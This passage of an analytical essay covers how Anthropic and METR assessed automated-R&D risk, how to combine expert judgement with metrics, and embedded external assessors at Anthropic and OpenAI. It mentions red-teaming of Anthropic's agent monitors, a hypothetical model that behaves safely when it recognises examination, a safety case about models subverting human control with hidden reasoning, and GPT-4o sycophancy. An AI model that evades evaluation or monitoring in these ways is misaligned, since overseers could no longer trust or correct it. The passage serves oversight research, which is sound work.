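One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted them among those who did not believe the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR called this a miscount. The accurate count was 15 people who put the chance below 50%, four of them only after a follow-up, and one who gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording and wrote an updated review on that assumption.

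Staff could also see from the form what was at stake. The title mentioned ASL-4, the next safety level, and the opening line described the survey as a main input to the decision on whether the model had reached it. The key question appeared under a label about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR classed the wording as a minor issue, but it could have pushed answers in the same direction as the follow-ups.

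A better form might not have solved the problem, because people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools were making them faster. They overestimated AI, so the trial does not suggest that Anthropic's staff underestimated Opus 4.6, but it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up or slows down their work. Anthropic's question was harder because it was about what the model could do with tools that nobody had built yet.

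### Why 16 agreeing colleagues don't give a probability

If the 16 answers came from a random sample of staff, the formula used earlier for 300 clean trials would give an upper bound of 17% (1 − 0.05^(1/16)) on the share of staff who would disagree. This is not a bound on the chance that the model has the ability, since everyone at a company can agree and be wrong.

To get from the answers to a probability, one has to know how often staff would say the same thing about a model that did have the ability. Suppose that they tick "unlikely" 90% of the time when a model lacks the ability and 50% of the time when it has it. Each "unlikely" then favours the view that the model lacks it by 1.8 to 1 (0.9/0.5), and each different answer favours the opposite view by 5 to 1 (0.5/0.1). If the answers are independent, multiplying these ratios gives:

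| Answers | What they favour |
|---|---|
| 16 "unlikely", as Anthropic reported | The model lacks the ability, by about 12,000 to 1 |
| 15 "unlikely" and one missing | The model lacks the ability, by about 6,700 to 1 |
| 11 "unlikely" and 5 others, as staff first answered | The model has the ability, by about 5 to 1 |

The 90% and 50% are invented, and other figures would give other odds. But with any similar figures, the five conversations change the odds far more than the eleven answers that nobody revisited. In this example, the conversations change the result from mild evidence of danger to overwhelming evidence of safety.

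The answers weren't independent either. Colleagues use the model through the same tools, read the same internal channels and hear each other's opinions. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, 16 people provide about as much evidence as three independent people, and three independent "unlikely" answers are only about six times as likely if the model lacks the ability as if it has it. Someone who initially saw a 20% chance that the model had the ability should lower that to about 4%. That is still a useful reduction, but it depends on error rates that nobody has measured. To measure them, Anthropic would need a model that clearly had the ability and a record of what staff had said about it beforehand.

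The follow-ups also make it hard to compare surveys. Before the follow-ups, 31% of respondents gave Opus 4.6 at least an even chance. In the later survey about Mythos Preview, which had no follow-ups, five of the 18 respondents (28%) gave the model at least an even chance. The published results therefore appear to show a rise from nobody to five people, although the first answers had hardly changed. This apparent rise is no evidence that the models differed in ability, but the samples are too small for the similar first answers to show that they were equally able.

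### A conclusion that METR accepted and an argument it didn't

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but thought the evidence in the report did not establish this. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

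Anthropic couldn't have known in February how those months would go. METR's agreement therefore shows that the conclusion was probably right, but it is much weaker evidence that Anthropic had good enough reasons for it at the time. The company may have had better reasons than the ones it published. It privately gave METR examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used the model. METR counted these as meaningful evidence of lower risk, though not enough by themselves.

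METR's most important objection was to the argument the survey was meant to support. Anthropic had reasoned that the risk was low if the model could not fully automate research. But progress might become enormously faster without full automation, if AI wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. METR marked itself "uncertain" about whether ruling out full automation was enough. Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry already covered models that "dramatically accelerate" research as well as those that automate it, yet most of the evidence it gave in February was about automation.

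The review also came late. METR began it on 6 March, ten days after Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview, and sent Anthropic the finished versions on 27 April. By then the company had a stronger model, which the review did not cover.

METR could not simply have replaced the survey with a better test. It measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, and it too was running short of long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and METR placed Mythos Preview "at the upper end" of what it could measure without new tasks.

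METR instead recommended a better survey, with more respondents, neutral wording, and either an option such as "<1% chance" or space to write any percentage. It also suggested tracking measures that might change earlier, such as how efficiently the company's training methods use computing power and how much it spends on different parts of AI research.

### From replacing researchers to doubling the pace

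In July, Anthropic added a threshold to its Responsible Scaling Policy that partly addresses METR's objection. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic can reach the threshold. It might have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it might observe, or expect, its models to improve as much in one year as they otherwise would in two.

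Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research, such as hiring or buying more computing power. The doubling therefore counts only if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. Anthropic must also think that the trend would probably lead to still faster progress if it continued.

The normal pace is hard to determine. Anthropic has to compare its progress both with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen under those conditions. Nobody can observe the pace Anthropic would have reached in 2026 without AI, so someone has to estimate it, and a low estimate makes a doubling easier to reach.

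The new threshold is easier to measure than whether a model could replace a researcher, because a team can plot its models' scores over time and compare the slopes. This brings Anthropic closer to Mikes's enthusiasts, who wanted a measure before they would speak about a risk. But much of the threshold still depends on judgement, because Anthropic has to judge what is "plausible" about the cause and can count progress that hasn't happened yet.

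### August: just under two

Anthropic said in its public Risk Report in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports how the two versions differed.

Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the report's figures for one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

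The public wording was accurate but, like the lowest box on the February survey, too broad. "Less than two" covers both 1.2 and 1.97, though only 1.97 is close to the threshold. A company whose models improve at 1.97 times the normal pace makes almost two years of normal progress in one year, falling short by about 11 days. No measure of AI progress is precise enough to detect that gap.

A mechanical rule would require reporting a figure of 1.97 as below the line. Even Fraser Bank's enthusiasts treated their number as approximate, tolerating economic capital of up to 120% of actual capital. Anthropic's public report treated its number as exact, and each choice happened to suit the company that made it. In private, Anthropic wrote about the same figure much as a sceptic would.

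In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Zinner notes, however, that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by then.

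### November: what METR measured

When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 before its September release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It could run only a few tests of its own, over ten working days.

By then METR had also begun a much larger study. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal records on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had scores for models Anthropic had not released but did not try the models itself.

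Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where someone can say clearly what counts as success. It draws on several estimates:

| Estimate of the pace | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Anthropic's models since October 2025, on a composite index |
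| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same trend under other assumptions |
| 1.4 times | The trend when the analysis includes all developers' models |
| About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise | The overall judgement of most of METR's team |

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In Mikes's terms this is second-order measurement, like economic capital, and it has a similar weakness. Staff must decide how much harder one task is than another before they can put both on one scale, just as bankers had to estimate correlations before they could add up risks. According to Brinsa, different assumptions about task difficulty produce the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. The 95% interval is narrower because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

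Even the narrower interval doesn't show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. Read loosely as a spread of probabilities around 1.9, it gives a roughly 40% chance that the true figure was above two. A company would act on a chance that high if it wanted evidence of safety, but not if it waited for proof of danger. The figure also depends on which models are included. It was lower, at 1.4, across all developers, and METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

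Unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that they rule out a single jump in progress, with Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the earlier pace. The public models alone left that explanation open. By his account, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in a system card about six weeks earlier. The estimate then rose to about 1.7 in another card and to 1.9 with the newest internal models.

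The dates also cast doubt on Anthropic's February report, which described progress as fairly steady over the previous year. METR dates the start of the faster trend to October 2025, four months before that report. Anthropic had said it had low confidence in its early-stage measurement, and with so few new models, anyone would have struggled to tell a new trend from noise. Still, the measurement did not detect the faster trend, even though it was the one most relevant to METR's objection in May.

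### How much of it was AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought other factors, such as hiring, had probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026 it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. METR called this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the figure. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

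If the pace was 1.9 times the old one and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI added 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9), and the pace without it would have been 1.18. That easily satisfies the policy's requirement that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. Whether the pace had doubled depends on the baseline. On these figures, Anthropic was moving 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, but only 1.6 times as fast as it would have without AI (1.9/1.18). To be double that 1.18 baseline, the pace would have to reach about 2.4 times the old one.

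Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, read the same results and concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares current progress with the earlier trend. The choice of baseline matters more to the disagreement than whether 1.9 is close enough to two.

Readers can't check the 80% themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR also said much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers might still have disagreed about the cause if everything had been published, but they could have seen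 why they disagreed.

Mikes's sceptics used the same method. People with wide access to the figures talked to those who had produced them and formed a view of what the figures left out. METR also put numbers on its doubts, as forecasters do. A number like 80% makes a judgement easier to discuss and, if better evidence appears, to correct. But METR did not calculate it from data, and it should carry no more weight than the experience of the people who chose it.

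### Why a 12-fold speed-up can mean a doubling

In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and its trial in early 2025 gives good reason to do so. Still, a 12-fold gain for individuals is consistent with the pace of progress only doubling.

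Cotra explains why with a simple model. AI improves because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. AI assistance speeds up the search for methods, while growth in computing power carries on as before. Call the two contributions to normal progress c (computing power) and s (better methods). If methods start to improve k times as fast, overall progress doubles when:

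c + k × s = 2 × (c + s), so k = 2 + c/s

k has to be 2.5 if computing power used to contribute half as much as better methods, and 3 if the two contributed equally. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and thinking faster doesn't give them more of it. Cotra assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter about equally, which means that a k-fold improvement takes k² times as much work, a speed-up of 6 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the necessary speed-up is now about 10 times.

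The model can also be used to estimate overall progress from staff speed. If staff were 12 times as fast, methods would improve about 3.5 times as fast (√12), and overall progress would be 2.2 to 2.6 times the old pace, before allowing for the easy ideas running out. In the February survey, the median estimate was that Opus 4.6 doubled people's productivity. By the same steps, that gives an overall pace of only 1.2 to 1.3 times the old one.

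This fits METR's estimate well, but only if we assume that work and experiments matter equally. If work mattered less, so that output grew with work to the power of 0.3 instead of its square root, the same 12-fold gain would give an overall pace of only 1.6 to 1.7. The polls therefore can't confirm that progress has doubled, but they do rule out the objection that staff who feel 12 times as fast must be wildly wrong if the models are improving only twice as fast.

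One researcher described to METR how AI had changed their work, which an emoji poll can't show. People used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now try far more of them. The gain might stop at some point, because more experiments compete for the same computing power and a faster experiment can still fail. Still, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

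### Met by expectation

Anthropic announced its decision in the documents for its public share offering, three versions of which Zinner compared. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a further amendment that it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models".

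The company said expressly that it had not based this determination on what it had observed from current models. Only the day before, it had reported in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. These statements are compatible, because the card is about one model and the determination is about where the company's research is heading. But the reversal since August is striking. A central estimate just below two had then been a reason to report that the company had not reached a doubling, yet Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, when METR's best estimate was 1.9.

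A good argument for relying on expectations is that a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it has been done, so a company that waits for the scores will always decide late. Goethebank's managers made that mistake in 2002, when they ignored a worsening trend in economic capital until the losses had reached the accounts. Anthropic, by contrast, acted on the trend. In Mikes's terms, this is scepticism working as it should, because people used the numbers as a sign of direction and decided for themselves what to do.

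However, the determination was not obviously inconvenient for Anthropic. A company selling shares has a legal reason to warn investors about risks and a commercial reason to tell them that its technology is improving ever faster, and the same sentence does both. Meeting the threshold also doesn't force the company to stop anything. According to Zinner, the policy's plans for this stage include recording critical AI development work, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, and doing more ambitious security research. The more demanding measures are only recommendations for the whole industry.

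METR's influence on the decision is also hard to judge. Before METR published anything, Anthropic had told investors that it might soon meet the threshold, but its researchers had been discussing the evidence with METR for weeks. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research, as Brinsa reports.

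Anthropic based its decision mainly on forecasts, and METR lists forecasts of future models' results among the material it could not share. The filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or by when. Without a figure and a date, nobody outside the company will be able to compare the forecast with later results on the index and tell whether it was right. Outsiders would not have needed Anthropic's reasoning to make that comparison.

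## How can a team combine numbers and judgement, and who can check it?

Anthropic's November determination drew on measured progress and forecasts, but the company did not publish how much weight it gave to each. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how to combine different kinds of evidence, though mostly for predictions that turn out right or wrong within a few years.

### Formulas and experts

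In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would break parole. An expert can form an opinion from all the information, or a fixed formula can combine it. Meehl found about twenty studies, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the expert.

William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies from medicine, psychology and education. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas clearly beat experts in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts clearly beat formulas in 6–16%. Experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from interviews.

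One likely reason is that people may weigh the same facts differently on different days. Experts' observations can still be useful, because a formula can take their ratings as inputs. A safety team could ask specialists to rate a model's help with a weapon, as Anthropic did, and then use a fixed rule to combine the ratings with the test scores.

Meehl also saw when to overrule a formula. If a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, someone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore that prediction. But experts tend to make such exceptions too often.

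The formulas in these studies usually got their weights from past cases with known outcomes, and AI developers have no past catastrophes to learn from. In 1979 Robyn Dawes showed that even formulas with equal weights often beat experts, so a team may not need exact weights. But Dawes also had known outcomes to check the formulas against. For rare harms, the research supports combining evidence consistently, but a team can't use it to choose a formula. It applies more directly to common problems, such as predicting which new attacks will get past a filter, because the team can soon check its predictions.

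### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method for questions on which experts disagree and data are scarce. Each expert gives a range for every unknown quantity, judging that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below the range and a 5% chance of falling above it. The experts also give ranges for test questions whose answers the organisers know.

Cooke's method gives more weight to experts whose ranges are narrow and contain the right answer about as often as they should. If an expert gives 20 ranges and is 90% sure of each, about 18 should contain the right answer. An expert with only 10 correct ranges would get almost no weight, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly less than once in 100,000 attempts.

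Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 professional studies. They calculated the experts' weights from some of the test questions and checked them on the rest. Combining the experts' answers with these weights worked better than weighting them equally in 26 of the 33. This supports the method, but the check covered only questions with known answers, and organisations use the method for questions whose answers are not yet known.

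A safety team could test its experts by asking them to predict results it will soon have, such as how many biologists will finish a protocol without a mistake that ruins it. That would at least show which experts are habitually overconfident. Nobody knows whether people who predict such results well are also better at judging whether a model could help cause a pandemic. The method also needs more experts to choose from than, say, three chemists.

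### Simulated risk workshops

Experts usually talk before they decide, and the way they reason may affect how they should run the meeting. *The effectiveness of risk assessments in risk workshops* (Bellora-Bienengräber, Harten and Meyer, 2023) used computer simulations to study this under Mikes's two calculative cultures. Nine simulated people each begin with some of the facts about one risk, take turns sharing them, and decide whether the risk is high or low.

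In an earlier simulation by the same researchers, the participants reasoned like quantitative enthusiasts, adjusting their probabilities gradually with each new fact. The 2023 participants reasoned like sceptics, looking for a view in which all the facts fit together. They fitted most new facts into their view without changing their minds, until one fact overturned it.

The sceptics' initial information was enough to judge about 69% of risks correctly. If they talked until they had shared everything, the majority was right 87% of the time, but this took 118 rounds on average. If they stopped once the group's average view had been stable for ten rounds, the majority was right only 78% of the time. A stable average view is therefore poor evidence that a sceptical team has finished its discussion, though it was a reasonable signal to stop in the enthusiasts' simulation.

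Agreement was a much better sign that an answer was right. About 60% of the sceptics' discussions reached a consensus, and the first consensus was right 98% of the time. Assuming those groups kept their answers to the end, the majority in the other groups was right only about 70% of the time, even when they had all the facts.

The order of speakers mattered too:

| Who gets priority | High risks judged correctly | Low risks judged correctly |
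|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random order) | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| People who think the risk is high | 95.1% | 69.0% |
| People who disagree most with the group | 82.1% | 85.5% |

Hearing worried people first helped sceptics catch high risks but caused many more false alarms. In the enthusiasts' simulation, it improved both kinds of judgement.

These results are only tentative guidance for real teams. The simulated people are honest and have no hidden aims, and Bellora-Bienengräber and colleagues call for field tests. In the simulation, a judgement is correct if it matches what someone with all the facts would conclude, but with a new AI danger, the most important fact may be one that nobody on the team has. The result on consensus is especially hard to apply to real teams. Anthropic's 16 colleagues appeared unanimous about Claude Opus 4.6 only after the company had gone back to the five who first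 gave a different answer.

### A worked decision

Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. The model then gets a reassuring test result, which is three times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. An expert who has worked with the model objects to its release, and such an objection is three times as likely if the model is dangerous. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the team can multiply the odds:

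after the test: 1/9 × 1/3 = 1/27, a chance of about 3.6%

after the objection: 1/27 × 3 = 1/9, a chance of 10%

Whether this matters depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose releasing a dangerous model would do 20 times as much harm as a delay. If the chance of danger is p, the expected harm is 20p from release and 1 from delay, so release is better only when p is below 5%. The test alone puts p below 5%, which would justify release, but the objection raises it above 5%, which favours delay.

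A much weaker objection would have been enough to raise the chance that the model is dangerous from 3.6% to 5%. It only has to be about 1.4 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. But an expert who objects to 90% of dangerous models and 70% of safe ones is only 1.3 times as likely to object to a dangerous one, which leaves the chance at 4.5%. A team therefore needs to know how often an expert objects, as well as how strongly.

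The team also needs to know what the objection is about. If the expert has noticed a danger that the test could not have detected, the good test result is no evidence against it. The objection then raises the estimate from the original 10% to 25%. OpenAI was in a similar position in April 2025, when its testers felt uneasy about GPT-4o and none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

So far the test and the expert have made their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that they share a blind spot, because one dangerous model in five recognises when people are examining it and behaves like a safe one. Let safe models pass the test 75% of the time and dangerous ones 25%, and let the expert approve them at the same rates. To keep the overall rate at 25%, the dangerous models that don't hide must pass only 12.5% of the time. The chance that a dangerous model gets past both checks is:

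0.2 × 0.75² + 0.8 × 0.125² = 0.125

With independent mistakes it would be half that (0.25² ≈ 0.063). Starting again from a 10% chance of danger, the team gets:

| Evidence | Independent mistakes | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes and the expert approves | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| The model passes and the expert objects | 10% | 6.9% |

When both signals are good, the blind spot doubles the remaining risk. That doesn't change the decision at a 5% limit, but it would at a 2% limit, which applies if the harm is 50 times as bad as a delay. More checks with the same blind spot could never bring the chance that the model is dangerous below about 2.2%, so the team would need a different kind of check, such as an analysis of the model's internal workings. When the signals conflict, the blind spot lowers the estimated risk, because it makes the test and the expert agree more often about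 dangerous models, so a disagreement is more likely to be a false alarm about a safe one.

Whether a team should hear worried people first depends on how bad a harmful release would be compared with a delay. If a real team had the simulated sceptics' error rates and reviewed 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, hearing worried people first would let through about 5 dangerous models instead of 12 or 13, but it would delay 279 safe models instead of 114. The benefit outweighs the extra delays only if a harmful release is more than about 23 times as bad as a delay. The ratio is surely far higher for a possible pandemic, but it may be lower for an annoying change in a chatbot's tone.

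All these figures are invented except the simulation's error rates. A real team won't know its likelihood ratios to one decimal place, and a calculation with made-up inputs can make a preference look more precise than it is. The calculation is mainly useful for showing people where they disagree. Two colleagues who reach different decisions can use it to find out whether they differ about the original 10%, the quality of the test or how bad a delay would be.

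### Safeguards inside the team

A team can write its decision rule before it has the results. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly does this by forbidding the release of a model with a High rating until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". The word "sufficiently" leaves much of the decision for later. A fuller rule would name the test, the result that would delay release and the person who may override it.

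Such a rule will sometimes delay a safe model because the test was bad. A company can also misuse it by setting the limit just above the score it expects, or by changing the limit when a model gets close. Giving an outsider a dated copy of the rule makes such misuse harder. A team should still be able to overrule the rule when it finds a decisive fact the rule leaves out, as in Meehl's broken-leg example, but it should log every exception and later count how many it regrets.

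Written dissent also protects against objections being lost before they reach the decision-maker. The senior officials who approved the Challenger launch never heard about the argument with Thiokol the night before. A middle manager can't leave out an objection if the decision-maker's file must include each one in the objector's own words, along with a reply.

Recording objections takes time, and it creates documents that a court could demand, so a company's lawyers may discourage frank wording. Staff may also object to everything to protect themselves, which makes each objection weaker evidence. Managers can point to a recorded objection as proof that they listened, even if they gave it no weight. The simulation also suggests that dissenters' facts can count in a sceptical team even if the dissenters don't dominate the meeting.

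A team can learn whose judgement to trust by scoring people's predictions. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, someone who gave it a 20% chance scores 0.64 (0.8²), and someone who gave it a 70% chance scores 0.09 (0.3²).

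The Brier score, which averages the squared error of probability forecasts, is almost useless for rare harms. If an accident happens in one case out of 100, a forecaster who always says 1% will average 0.0099, and one who always says 0% will average 0.0100. Telling them apart by score would take a very large number of cases, even though the second forecaster believes accidents are impossible. Teams should therefore score predictions about more common events, such as whether an outside tester will break a filter within a week. This takes modest effort, but forecasters can improve their record by predicting easy things, so somebody else should choose the questions.

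A team can also write a safety case, the kind of structured argument that safety engineers use. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, is examining four claims at OpenAI that work in this way. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: training did not reward models for subverting human control, hard tests do not bring out such behaviour, models have not tried it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Laying out the claims shows how they depend on each other. For example, a clean record from internal use is much weaker evidence if subversive reasoning would leave no visible trace.

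Safety cases take a lot of expert time, and the people who write them may look only for evidence that supports the conclusion. In 2006 a fire on a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan killed all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the case had missed the danger, largely because people assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the case as paperwork. A team can reduce this risk by paying someone to look for flaws in the case before anyone approves it.

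### METR inside Anthropic

Insiders can weaken any of these safeguards if nobody else sees the records. In a post about external testing, OpenAI describes outside assessors as protection against "self-confirmation". For years, though, companies mostly gave outsiders a finished or nearly finished model to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the incident happened much earlier in development.

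An embedded assessor works inside the company, with access to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first case to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Over the summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

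On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require the team to remove certain sensitive information but cannot veto its reports.

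The loss of the veto matters. Under the earlier terms, Anthropic could have blocked publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic removed nothing from the review, and the METR reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But when a company has a veto, readers see only the reviews it lets through, so every favourable review is less convincing, even if the company never uses the veto.

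Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, evaluators are meant to examine the private material and share their reasoning. The company says they should hold no equity in Anthropic. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees, though it uses a lot of free access to the companies' models. This access creates a smaller conflict of interest than a fee would, but METR would find it hard to do its work without it.

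Companies can still redact so much that readers have little to judge. After Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence about the pace of its research, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kinds of evidence are missing. In an earlier review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) saw the full text and assessed the scope of the redactions and whether the stated reasons for them were good. An outside reviewer with this access can tell readers whether a company redacted a passage to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment.

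Anthropic has compared its METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. JPMorgan had dozens of these examiners during the London Whale losses, but a Senate investigation found that the bank had left data on the losing portfolio out of its regular reports to them. It also found that the regulator had failed to follow up on repeated breaches of risk limits it knew about. On-site examiners help only if they can find information they haven't been sent and get someone to act on it. Bank examiners also have legal powers that METR lacks.

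### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations with narrower tasks.

| Assessor | What it examines | A notable term |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
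| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and probably its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | No publication of results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and OpenAI pays for computing but gives Transluce no fee. OpenAI must approve participants and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like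 access.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because outsiders know least about those models and internal models caused the Hugging Face incident. The committee will see the results, so they could still influence a decision, but the public won't know whether they did.

OpenAI also restricts what assessors can learn from conversation. Apollo Research may publish something an OpenAI employee has said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

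NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "tell you what you're missing", and complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards exist yet for this kind of work.

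These rules could easily hide a concern like the GPT-4o testers' unease, because an employee with a vague worry is unlikely to raise it if the company must first hear about the conversation. The confirmation rule has a fair purpose, since a remark over lunch may be wrong, but assessors could check such remarks themselves before publishing them.

Charnock and colleagues recommend stronger terms, under which assessors would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company would have to give them anything they asked for or state a specific reason for refusing. It could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. Serious concerns would go to the board, and to a government body if the board failed to deal with them. Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to these terms than OpenAI's, but neither company has to follow an assessor's advice.

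Companies also choose their own assessors. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose its four well, though he thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### Do audits check what matters?

Michael Power, whose theory of risk measurement Mikes tested in the banks, made a broader objection in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors often check an organisation's system of controls but not the work itself, and that organisations then reshape their activities to make them easier to check. These audits reassure people even though nobody has examined what could go wrong.

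Some developments in AI fit the pattern Power described well. Anthropic's promised yearly review will cover whether the company followed its procedures but not whether its decisions were right. OpenAI's confirmation rule favours documented findings over things people know but haven't written down. Even Charnock and colleagues, who want much more scrutiny, chose their first three areas partly because these seem practical to assess soon. Starting with what is practical to assess is sensible, but it is also how the pattern begins.

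Other assessments don't fit a checklist. The METR employee who attacked Anthropic's monitors tested whether they worked, which a review of the monitoring policy would not have done. METR (2026) accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February report on automated research but rejected the argument for it, and a checklist could not record that judgement. METR's later study estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which is very hard to audit, and its answer had wide uncertainty.

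Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reaches a conclusion close to Power's from the opposite starting point. Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to cleanly verify or refute, so it is too early to talk about auditing. Instead, Cotra says outsiders should investigate the most important questions as scientists would and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers could then judge the evaluators too, and a company would gain less from hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra works at METR and so has an interest in this kind of work, but the argument doesn't depend on who does the work.

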